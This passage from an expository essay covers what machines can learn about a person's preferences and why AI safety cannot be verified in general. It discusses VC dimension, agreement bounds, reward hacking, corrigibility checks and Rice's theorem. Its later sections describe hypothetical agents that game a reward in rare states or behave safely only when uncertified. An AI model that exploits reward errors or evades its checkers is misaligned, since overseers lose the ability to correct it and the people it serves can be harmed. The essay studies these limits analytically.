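If the machine asks random questions and then guesses any ideal that fits the answers, it will mispredict a later choice only when that choice's midpoint lies between its guess and her ideal. One range just above her ideal contains 5% of all midpoints, and a matching range lies just below it. If at least one question had its midpoint in each range, the guess can't lie beyond either of them, so the machine mispredicts at most 5% of new choices. The probability that *n* questions all miss a given range is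 $0.95^n$, so the method fails with probability at most $2\times0.95^n$, which drops below 5% at *n* = 72. A machine that picks its own questions needs only six to find an ideal between 0 and 600 to within 5 millilitres, because each answer halves the remaining interval.

Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, apply a general theorem from 1989 to preferences. Under a technical condition, a family is PAC-learnable if and only if its VC dimension *V* is finite. The number of random choices the machine needs is then of the order of

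$$\frac{V+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the share of new choices it may get wrong and δ is the probability that it does worse.

The family of all rankings fails this test when there are infinitely many options. The machine can then ask Maya about any number of pairs of lunches without repeating a lunch, and some ranking will fit whatever she answers. So no number of choices fixed in advance is enough. With ten lunches, the VC dimension of all rankings without ties is 9, because any ten different pairs include a loop, and some answers would make her preferences circular, which no ranking allows.

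Even a natural restriction on preferences may leave the VC dimension infinite. Suppose Maya still has an ideal amount of soup and likes bowls less the further they are from it in either direction, but may mind too much soup more than too little. She chooses between 100 and 600 millilitres, between 200 and 500, and between 300 and 400. If her ideal lies between 300 and 400, any combination of answers is possible, because her liking can fall at different rates on the two sides. The same is true of any number of pairs nested this way, so the VC dimension is infinite. Basu and Echenique give these "single-peaked" preferences as an example of a finite dimension, but their argument overlooks the case where the ideal lies between the two amounts on offer.

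Their main results are about bets whose payoffs depend on which of several states of the world is true. They assume the value of each payoff is known, so the machine has to learn only how the person deals with uncertainty.

| How the person values a bet | VC dimension with *s* states | 10 states | 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value under one set of probabilities | *s* | 10 | 20 |
| Choquet expected utility: weights on events that need not add up as probabilities do | From $\binom{s}{s/2}$ to $2^s+1$ | 252 to 1,025 | 184,756 to 1,048,577 |
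| The worst expected value under several sets of probabilities | Infinite for three or more states | Infinite | Infinite |

With 20 states and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 460 choices for the first model and at least 3.7 million for the second, ignoring constants. Economists developed the second and third models because many people avoid bets with unknown odds, which the first model can't explain. A more realistic account of Maya may therefore need far more data. Extra assumptions can reduce the amount needed. For example, the third model becomes learnable if the number of extreme points in the set of probabilities is limited. But the number of parameters doesn't reliably indicate how much data a model needs, since some families with a single parameter have an infinite VC dimension.

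Preferences over time follow a similar pattern. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) finds that if each of *T* periods can have its own discount, the VC dimension is between *T* − 1 and *T* + 1. With more structured discounting, it grows only with the logarithm of *T*. For a year of daily lunches, the VC dimension would be about 365 in the first case and roughly 10 in the second.

### Learning eventually

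An infinite VC dimension rules out a bound that holds for every source of questions, but the machine may still succeed eventually. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) gives conditions under which the machine's estimates converge on the true preference. The questions must include options arbitrarily close to every possible option, and must eventually compare every pair of the options they include. Whenever one option is at least as good as another, some slight change to the two must make the first strictly better. Finally, the family of preferences must be closed, meaning that it contains the limit of any converging sequence of its members.

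Without closure, the machine can fit every answer and still learn the wrong preference. Suppose Maya always prefers more soup, and the machine never asks about an empty bowl. It may guess that she likes an empty bowl as much as a full one, likes a tiny portion least, and likes larger portions progressively more. When her answers about tiny portions refute this, it moves the least-liked portion closer to zero. Each guess fits all her answers so far, but the guesses converge to a preference that treats an empty bowl as just as good as any other.

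Chambers and colleagues also allow for mistakes. Their learner picks the preference that contradicts the fewest answers. It doesn't need to know how often people err or which errors they make, as long as they choose the better of any two options more than half the time. This assumption is much weaker than Boltzmann rationality, but Maya's weakness for sugar still violates it and would lead the learner to infer that she prefers cake.

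If the VC dimension is finite, the number of choices this learner needs is at most of the order of $\ln(1/\delta)/r^2$, where *r* is the smallest loss of predictive accuracy that an unacceptably wrong preference can cause. If a serious misunderstanding of Maya would lower the machine's accuracy by only one percentage point, *r* is 0.01, and with δ = 0.05 the formula gives about 30,000 choices, ignoring constant factors. The learner therefore needs many choices to learn preferences that matter a great deal but seldom affect a choice.

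Learning utilities takes more care than learning rankings. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) point out that even when a machine's estimate of someone's preferences is exactly right, the utilities it produces can converge to a limit that misrepresents them. For instance, after its *k*th batch of data it might assign curry a utility of 5 + 2/*k*, soup 5 + 1/*k* and salad 5. These numbers rank every dish and every gamble correctly for every *k*, but they all converge to 5, which would mean the person doesn't care what she eats. Since more money is better, one can prevent this for lotteries over money by fixing the utility of the smallest payoff at 0 and that of the largest at 1. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert prove that the utilities then converge whenever the estimated preferences do.

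With noisy choices between bundles of *d* goods, and utilities that don't change too steeply, their bound on the error after *n* choices is

$$\bar C\left(K\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)^{1/d}$$

where $\bar C$ and *K* are constants. With two goods, the machine needs 16 times as many choices to halve this bound. With ten goods, it needs about a million times as many. A learner may do better than the bound guarantees, especially if it can assume more about the shape of the utility function.

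### Learning to pursue a given goal

Even a machine that already has Maya's utility function must learn how the world responds to its actions. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) consider objectives that score every infinite history of states and actions. They call an objective PAC-learnable if some method finds a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of steps bounded in terms of only ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. They prove that every computable objective is PAC-learnable.

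The proof relies on the same fact as the button example, that a program calculating the score to within ε/6 must stop after reading finitely many days of any history. A single horizon *H* is long enough for all histories. Otherwise the program could read arbitrarily far before stopping, and since each day has only finitely many continuations, some endless history would keep it reading forever. Histories that agree up to day *H* get the same output from the program, so their true scores differ by at most ε/3. The learner can therefore replace everything after day *H* with a fixed filler, treat the whole history so far as the current state, and give a single reward on day *H*. This is an ordinary task with a deadline, which known algorithms can solve to within ε/3 from a bounded number of samples. The filler can distort the values of the learned policy and the best policy by up to ε/3 each,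 so the learned policy is within ε of the best.

The bound may be far too large to be useful, because Yang and colleagues require it only to be finite. In the earlier example with two dishes and two possible reactions, 66 lunches have about $5\times10^{39}$ histories, and this proof counts each as a separate state. Much faster methods exist for discounted rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Some objectives that fail the computability condition are still PAC-learnable.

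Goals without a deadline can be impossible to PAC-learn. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for goals that use words like "always" and "eventually". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a goal in this language is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the agent has achieved it. This condition excludes "eventually press the button" and "never press the button", which also have no computable score.

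Suppose the canteen wants a permit to serve lunch on its terrace, however long that takes. Each day, the machine can send the application to one of two offices. One office approves it with probability *p* and the other rejects it for good with probability *p*. Otherwise, nothing happens. The machine can practise in a simulator, but until it has seen an approval or a rejection, it can only guess which office is which. To be right with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least

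$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

attempts. For δ = 0.05, this is 230 attempts if *p* is 1%, and about 2.3 million if *p* is one in a million. The machine doesn't know *p*, so no number of attempts fixed in advance is enough. But the choice of office matters enormously, because always using the right one leads to a permit with probability 1, and always using the wrong one never does.

A deadline removes the problem. If the permit is useful only within the next 100 days and *p* is one in a million, neither office is likely to answer in time, so a wrong guess makes almost no difference. A known minimum for *p* also helps, since the machine can then calculate how long to practise. Yang and colleagues mention a third approach, in which the machine learns for a fixed time and then reports how far its policy might be from the best one, though it may have to report that the policy could be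 as bad as possible.

Both theorems take the objective as given and are about learning the environment. If a machine has inferred the wrong reward for Maya, even a strong PAC guarantee ensures only that, with high probability, it will pursue that wrong reward almost optimally.

### Agreement among many participants

A machine that serves many people also has to exchange information with them. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that honest Bayesian reasoners who start from the same prior cannot disagree once their opinions are common knowledge. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two such reasoners can, with high probability, bring their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 to within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits. For ε = 0.01, this is on the order of 10,000 bits, no matter how much each of them knows.

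Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, extends this model to *N* people and machines, *M* objectives and different priors. Objective *j* is a function $f_j$ that gives every possible state of the world a number between 0 and 1, and each participant has private information about the state. They agree if, for every objective and every pair of participants *i* and *k*,

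$$\Pr\bigl(\lvert\mathbb{E}_i[f_j]-\mathbb{E}_k[f_j]\rvert\le\varepsilon\bigr)>1-\delta$$

where $\mathbb{E}_i$ is participant *i*'s expectation after the conversation. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, every method of communication needs at least on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. With ε = 0.01 and logarithms to base 2, this gives the following numbers, before constants.

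| Objectives | Participants | Bits | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 66,000 | 8 kilobytes, about as much as a short essay |
| 1 million | 10 | 660 million | 83 megabytes |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 6.6 trillion | 830 gigabytes |
| 100 | 8 billion | $4\times10^{22}$ | 5 billion terabytes |

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. But the bound grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, *M*, so it becomes exponential only if *M* is exponential in some other quantity, as in Nayebi's example of having as many objectives as possible states. A million is already a generous count of humanity's separate values, and for a group of ten, the amount of data the bound requires for that many objectives would fit in any phone's storage.

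The objectives would also have to be unrelated. Someone who knows what Maya thinks of ten dishes can usually guess what she thinks of an eleventh. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) uses the VC dimension to measure this kind of relatedness for issues with two options. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of issues on which the positions under consideration allow every combination of answers, and it can be small even if there are infinitely many issues.

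The number in the last row of the table is enormous because the criterion requires every pair of participants to agree, and eight billion people form about $3\times10^{19}$ pairs. A machine that cooks for all of them only needs to know what each person wants. That takes eight billion conversations, and the machine can hold many of them at once.

### The gap between the bounds

Nayebi also gives a method that always reaches agreement. For each objective, the participants first exchange messages until their beliefs are compatible with a common prior, and then keep announcing their expectations until these are close. The number of messages is at most of the order of

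$$MN^2D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

where *D* is the largest number of possible states for any objective. Nayebi describes the bounds as matching closely, up to polynomial terms, for a broad class of methods. These terms can be very large. With 100 objectives, ten participants, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the second term is $10^{19}$ messages, whereas the lower bound is 66,000 bits. The true cost could lie anywhere in between.

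The number of states is more likely than the number of values to make the required communication exponentially large. Fifty yes-or-no facts about a situation give $2^{50}$ states, or about $10^{15}$. Nayebi proves a lower bound on communication that grows in proportion to the number of states, *D*, for methods in which participants first establish a common prior in a certain standard way and no single bit changes their beliefs too abruptly. The bound applies to the worst case, in which the participants' beliefs about different states need not follow any pattern. Real people disagree about a state mostly because they disagree about something more general, such as whether spicy food is unhealthy, and resolving that disagreement can settle many states at once.

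### Agreement without knowledge

Two people can agree even when both are badly informed. Suppose two cooks each toss a coin to decide whether to salt the soup. The soup is good only if exactly one of them salts it. Each cook knows only their own toss, so each gives the soup a 50% chance of being good. Their estimates agree, and sharing them changes neither. But if one cook told the other how their coin landed, the other would know whether the soup was good. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when an agreed estimate is approximately correct.

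If Maya takes part in the conversation, knows her own tastes and reports them honestly, a machine that agrees with her about how much she likes curry is right about it and has learned her preference. But all participants in Nayebi's model use the same functions $f_j$ and differ only in what they believe about the state. To represent uncertainty about Maya's tastes, a designer has to make her tastes part of the state and specify how they determine the value of each outcome. If Maya doesn't know whether she would be happier with salad, her agreement with the machine doesn't establish whether she would be.

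Reaching agreement may also take more communication than a good decision requires. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) examines a procedure in which participants announce which action they expect to be best until they agree. This can take arbitrarily many bits even when a short exchange of other information would be enough to choose well. In problems that need more communication, the value of the action they agree on can be exponentially lower. A lower bound on the communication needed for agreement is therefore not necessarily a lower bound on the communication needed to act well for people.

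### Rare situations and reward hacking

Nayebi also drops the assumption of unlimited computation and considers participants who can only evaluate outcomes and sample from one another's beliefs, and who try to imitate perfect Bayesian reasoners. The time bound for this method grows exponentially with *D*. Even for two participants with a common prior, one objective and tolerances of one half, the bound is a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. But this is an upper bound for one method, so it doesn't show that other methods are slow, and people can reach simple agreements quickly without trying to imitate perfect Bayesians.

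Nayebi's lower bound for these methods is more informative. If two participants' beliefs differ by a small amount ν, possibly because of a single rare state, the method can need on the order of 1/ν samples before the conversation starts. A machine needs about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a situation that occurs once in a million cases. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a machine earns a high score by exploiting an error in its reward, is "globally inevitable" when there are many states and few samples.

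The theorem supports the weaker conclusion that sampling will leave errors in rare states. A wrong value for a one-in-a-million situation hardly changes the machine's average performance as long as the situation stays that rare. The errors become dangerous when the machine searches for the highest score and so steers towards the states where the score is wrong. For instance, if the canteen's machine has never seen a customer whose medicine reacts badly with grapefruit, it will rarely harm anyone with an ordinary menu. It will harm many more people if it starts advertising grapefruit to hospital patients because they rate it highly. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the states where errors would be most dangerous, which makes sense even if reward hacking is avoidable.

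### A proposed trilemma

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model with a reward model learned from people's comparisons. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that no RLHF system can represent diverse human values, withstand disturbances and remain computationally feasible at once. They claim that the computation needed to achieve the first two grows as $2^d$, where *d* is the number of dimensions of the context. They state this trilemma informally and do not prove it. They describe their arguments as "complexity sketches" that may overstate the computation needed in specific cases.

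The definitions Sahoo and colleagues use are also easier to satisfy than the claim suggests. They count a system as representative if its estimate of a policy's average value across the population is within ε of the truth. By a standard inequality, about 18,400 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate an average between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 with 95% probability, whether the population is a city or the whole world. Estimating the averages for a million policies at once takes about 87,500. Sahoo and colleagues say global representation requires 10 to 100 million samples. Their definition of robustness allows a small share δ of disturbances to cause failure, so a policy that withstands about 3,000 random disturbances without failing is likely to meet the definition for δ = 0.001. Finding such a policy may still be hard, but the paper doesn't prove that it is.

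An average is a poor measure of diversity. If 90% of people rate curry at 1 and 10% rate it at 0, a system that reports 0.9 is perfectly representative by this definition, even if it then serves curry to everyone. Sahoo and colleagues cite a theorem that no single reward can capture such divided preferences, however much data is collected. A separate reward for each group would solve this, and with two groups it takes about twice the resources, not exponentially more.

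The factor $2^d$ would make sense if people's preferences in each context were unrelated to their preferences in every other. If 50 yes-or-no features describe each lunch, there are about $10^{15}$ possible lunches, and a machine that assumes no pattern in Maya's tastes has to learn about them one by one. If she instead scores each lunch by adding up the weights of its features, the VC dimension is at most 50, and for ε = δ = 0.05 the formula gives about 1,060 comparisons before constants. Her real tastes are probably in between, since she may like yoghurt with curry but not with soup.

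Sahoo and colleagues make a stronger case when they criticise current practice. They report that developers typically collect between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons, often from people with similar backgrounds, and select raters who tend to agree with one another. Hiring more raters of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without making it more representative. Developers could fix much of this by choosing raters at random from the population they intend to serve.

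## Proving that a program serves human preferences

Even if the canteen's machine has learned exactly what Maya wants, she may ask for proof that its program will act accordingly. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 implies that no general checker can correctly report, for every program, whether it serves her preferences.

### Rice's theorem

According to Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of what it computes. What a program computes is which output, if any, it gives for each input. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Never outputs the word *curry*" is a non-trivial property of what a program computes. "Is at most 100 lines long" is not a property of what a program computes, because two programs of different lengths can compute the same thing.

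To prove this, suppose a checker could decide such a property, and consider a program that runs forever on every input. We can assume this program lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property, which the checker also decides.) Since the property is non-trivial, some other program *g* has it. To find out whether a program *p* halts on an input *w*, we can write a program *q* that first runs *p* on *w*, ignores the result, and then runs *g* on *q*'s own input. If *p* halts on *w*, *q* computes exactly what *g* computes, so it has the property. If *p* runs forever, *q* never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. Running the checker on *q* would therefore solve the halting problem.

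### Ordering as Maya would

Suppose every menu offers one or more of curry, soup and salad. There are seven possible menus, so a table with seven lines can record what Maya would order from each. For any program *p* and input *w*, let *q* be a program that reads the menu, runs *p* on *w*, and then looks up her order in the table. Then *q* orders as Maya would if and only if *p* halts on *w*. A checker that could decide for every program whether it orders as she would could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists, even though her preferences are simple and the checker would know them completely.

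A checker can still do some of the verification, depending on how many situations it has to cover and whether each order has a time limit.

| What the checker examines | What it can do in general |
|---|---|
| Seven menus, with a time limit | Decide whether the program orders as Maya would |
| Seven menus, without a time limit | Confirm that it does, but not always that it doesn't |
| An endless series of days, with a time limit | Confirm that it doesn't, but not always that it does |
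| An endless series of days, without a time limit | Not always confirm either |

A time limit is not enough when the program must order correctly every day forever. The program could order correctly on day *n* unless *p* has halted within *n* steps. It would answer promptly every day, but it would order correctly forever only if *p* never halts. Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove a similar result for AI agents in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They model an agent as a language model that runs other programs as tools. If the agent's record of past events can grow without limit, no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent will ever run a dangerous program, even if every decision and every tool finishes on time.

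### Choices made by machines

The reduction with the table comes from Schipper's *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?* (2010), which uses it in a dispute about economics. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer had argued that economists should rely only on evidence from choices, and that "*x* is better for her than *y*" means only that she would choose *x*. Schipper imagines a black box that picks *x*. On Gul and Pesendorfer's view, *x* is better for whatever is in the box. Most economists would withdraw that conclusion if they learned that the box contained a machine, but they could not learn this from its choices, because a machine with a table can match any choices a person makes from a finite set of menus. Schipper concludes that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can reveal, including the assumption that the chooser is a human being with welfare.

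Schipper argues that no general procedure can identify the machines whose choices reveal a preference relation, in answer to the possible reply that these machines have welfare too. For any consistent list of axioms about choice, no program can decide for every machine whether its choices satisfy them.

The argument from the machine with a table is convincing without computability theory. The canteen's machine may order soup very consistently, but nobody infers that it enjoys soup. The undecidability result adds less because it depends on machines that may never answer. Once a machine has answered all seven menus, anyone can check its choices against the axioms. As Schipper points out, the result also applies to procedures that read the machine's code, so the problem is not specific to evidence from choices.

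Schipper also proves that a deadline makes the question decidable. He objects that choice theory doesn't supply one, and that a machine may pass the test with an hour per choice but fail it with a minute. Choosing a reasonable deadline would require information beyond the machine's choices, about how it makes them. These objections matter for a theory meant to cover every possible chooser, but a canteen can use its closing time as the deadline. The theorem also doesn't limit what a machine can learn about Maya, because it assumes only that she has a definite choice for each menu.

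### What follows for AI systems

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort dozens of theorems and conjectures by the mechanism behind them. They class Rice's theorem as a limit on deduction, and treat the impossibility of verifying software and the behaviour of intelligent agents as a corollary. They put Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and rewards in a different class, for cases where different causes produce the same data. They conclude that the limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. That is true of a method that has to work for every system, but an individual system can have a complete guarantee, such as a program that only looks up Maya's order in a correct table.

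*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies the halting problem to corrigibility, a machine's acceptance of correction and shutdown. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves if a program *p* halts and otherwise does nothing. Therefore, no program can decide for every agent whether it will ever misbehave. Nayebi adds that giving the checking program an oracle from the arithmetical hierarchy doesn't remove the limit, but that result lets the agents use the oracle too. If the agents are ordinary programs, a halting oracle would be enough to decide the question, because any misbehavior happens after finitely many steps.

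Nayebi concludes that overseers must restrict themselves to a decidable class of agents, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on incentives, detection and response. Since developers are unlikely to accept the restriction, Nayebi proposes checking only a fixed number of steps. Nayebi states that a randomised program can then decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation is zero.

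No fast checker can decide for every agent whether its probability of misbehaving is zero, unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised algorithms, which most researchers doubt. Suppose an agent tosses 100 coins, uses the results as values for the variables in a logical formula, and misbehaves only if the formula comes out true. The checker would then have to decide whether the formula has a solution. If there is exactly one, the agent misbehaves with probability $2^{-100}$, and no realistic number of trial runs would reveal it. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) uses a similar construction to prove that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as showing that a formula has no solution. Tolerating a small probability of misbehaving doesn't help if the tolerance is below the smallest nonzero probability the agent could have.

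A larger tolerance does help, because a few thousand trial runs without a violation are good evidence that violations are rare under the same conditions.

### Machines built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, argue that designers should build systems whose alignment follows from their construction, since no program can verify an arbitrary system afterwards. They assume a "judge" function that returns "true" if an output is acceptable for a given input. If a neural network always halts and its input has *L* bits, a checker can run it on all $2^L$ inputs and apply the judge to each result. This takes about a million runs if the input is 20 yes-or-no facts about a lunch, but about $2\times10^{90}$ runs if it is 300 such facts, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

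They also describe an easier method, which is to run the judge on every output the network produces and replace any output it rejects with one known to be acceptable. Suppose the judge rejects every dish that lists peanuts as an ingredient, and the replacement is a soup that doesn't list them. The machine will then never order Maya a dish with listed peanuts, whatever the network proposes. The proof takes a few lines and doesn't require anyone to understand the network.

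Loops can undo these guarantees. A language model that must stop after a fixed number of words always halts, but an agent that calls it in a loop may not. Melo and colleagues therefore want the whole agent to reach a final state within a limited number of steps. A step counter could enforce this, or the agent's utility function could include a penalty for time that eventually exceeds any reward. The counter seems safer, because the penalty works only if the agent maximises that utility function, which is part of what the checker is supposed to establish.

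If the agent always reaches a final state and can make only finitely many observations at each step, it has finitely many possible histories, and a checker can examine them all. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that although this makes alignment decidable, the agent may still be misaligned and the check impractical. They suggest a limit on the order of $2^{80}$ as tractable, but $2^{80}$ steps would take one processor about 38 million years at a billion steps per second.

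Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that such a check covers only one finite system at a time. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. If a machine rewrites its own program, the old certificate may no longer apply, and no program can decide in general whether the new version will still have the safety property. This is correct, but the canteen could require a separate proof for each new version before installing it. Checking a written proof is mechanical, so the proof checker can be a much simpler program than the machine whose safety it certifies. The canteen may then have to refuse a harmless improvement because nobody can find a proof.

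### Checkers that may answer "unknown"

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that no verifier of highly capable systems can always be right, conclusive and fast. The canteen doesn't need its checker to always be conclusive. For example, the checker could approve only programs whose text has a standard form in which every order passes through the peanut filter, and answer "unknown" for all others. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to this test, because the theorem covers properties of what a program computes and the test checks the form of its text. The checker will fail to approve many safe programs, but the canteen needs only one program it can trust.

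Franco and Gershenson prove that every certification method that never approves an unsafe agent also fails to approve some safe one. In a canteen version of their example, on day *n* the agent runs the certification method on its own code for *n* steps. It orders soup unless the method has approved it, in which case it does something dangerous. Approval would make the agent unsafe, so a method that never approves unsafe agents never approves this one. The agent therefore orders soup every day and is safe, but the method never certifies it. A practical canteen agent would not need this design, and Franco and Gershenson say that safe agents may be possible and that only complete verification is impossible.

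The example is contrived, but ordinary systems can also be hard to check. Developers train large neural networks instead of writing them line by line together with a proof, so there may be no short argument for why a network behaves well. Franco and Gershenson study agents with limits on the running time of tools, the size of stored values and the length of the record. Such an agent must eventually stop or repeat itself, so a program can decide whether the agent is safe, provided the program can recognise a dangerous action. Removing any one of the three limits makes the question undecidable again.

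Even with all three, the check can take impractically long. If an agent remembers its last 20 entries and each entry can have ten values, a tester who sees only its responses may need more than $10^{20}$ trials. Reading the code doesn't remove the difficulty in the worst case, because the problem is PSPACE-complete. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites related results, including a 2017 proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results, and that particular systems or properties may be easy to verify.

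### Stating what to prove

The peanut filter is easy to verify because its rule is easy to state. But the proof covers only the listed ingredients, and the list may be wrong. A proof that the machine serves Maya's preferences would also need a formal statement of those preferences. Melo and colleagues assume that the judge function already exists, and say that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. Franco and Gershenson assume that they have an example of a dangerous program, and consider it practically impossible to define danger mathematically.

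Großmann divides the problem of specifying a target into normative, epistemic and dynamic parts. In Maya's case, the normative part is deciding whether the machine should follow her breakfast plan to eat salad or her wish for cake at the counter. The epistemic part is finding out what she wants and what each lunch will do to her. The dynamic part is that her tastes may change, perhaps because of what the machine serves. If they do, a proof about last year's preferences would still be valid, but it would no longer be about what she wants. Better proof methods would not solve any of these problems, because the problems all concern which statement to prove.

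A proof also does not correct mistakes in the specification. If a designer proves that the machine always maximises the shaped reward, the machine will keep ordering soup even after the pill has made curry the better choice.

A designer can avoid some of this by proving only that the program meets conditions that are easy to state, such as "no listed peanuts" and "ask before spending more than 20 euros". These proofs can rule out particular harms, but they can't show that Maya would have chosen the lunch.

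The specification could instead refer to her own judgement, for example by defining an acceptable lunch as one she would approve after ideal reflection. This definition is short and can be made precise, as Christiano showed with his emulated human. But to check even one lunch, the judge function must predict where her reflection would end. Even a view she has held for decades may change, as her view of the lamb curry did.
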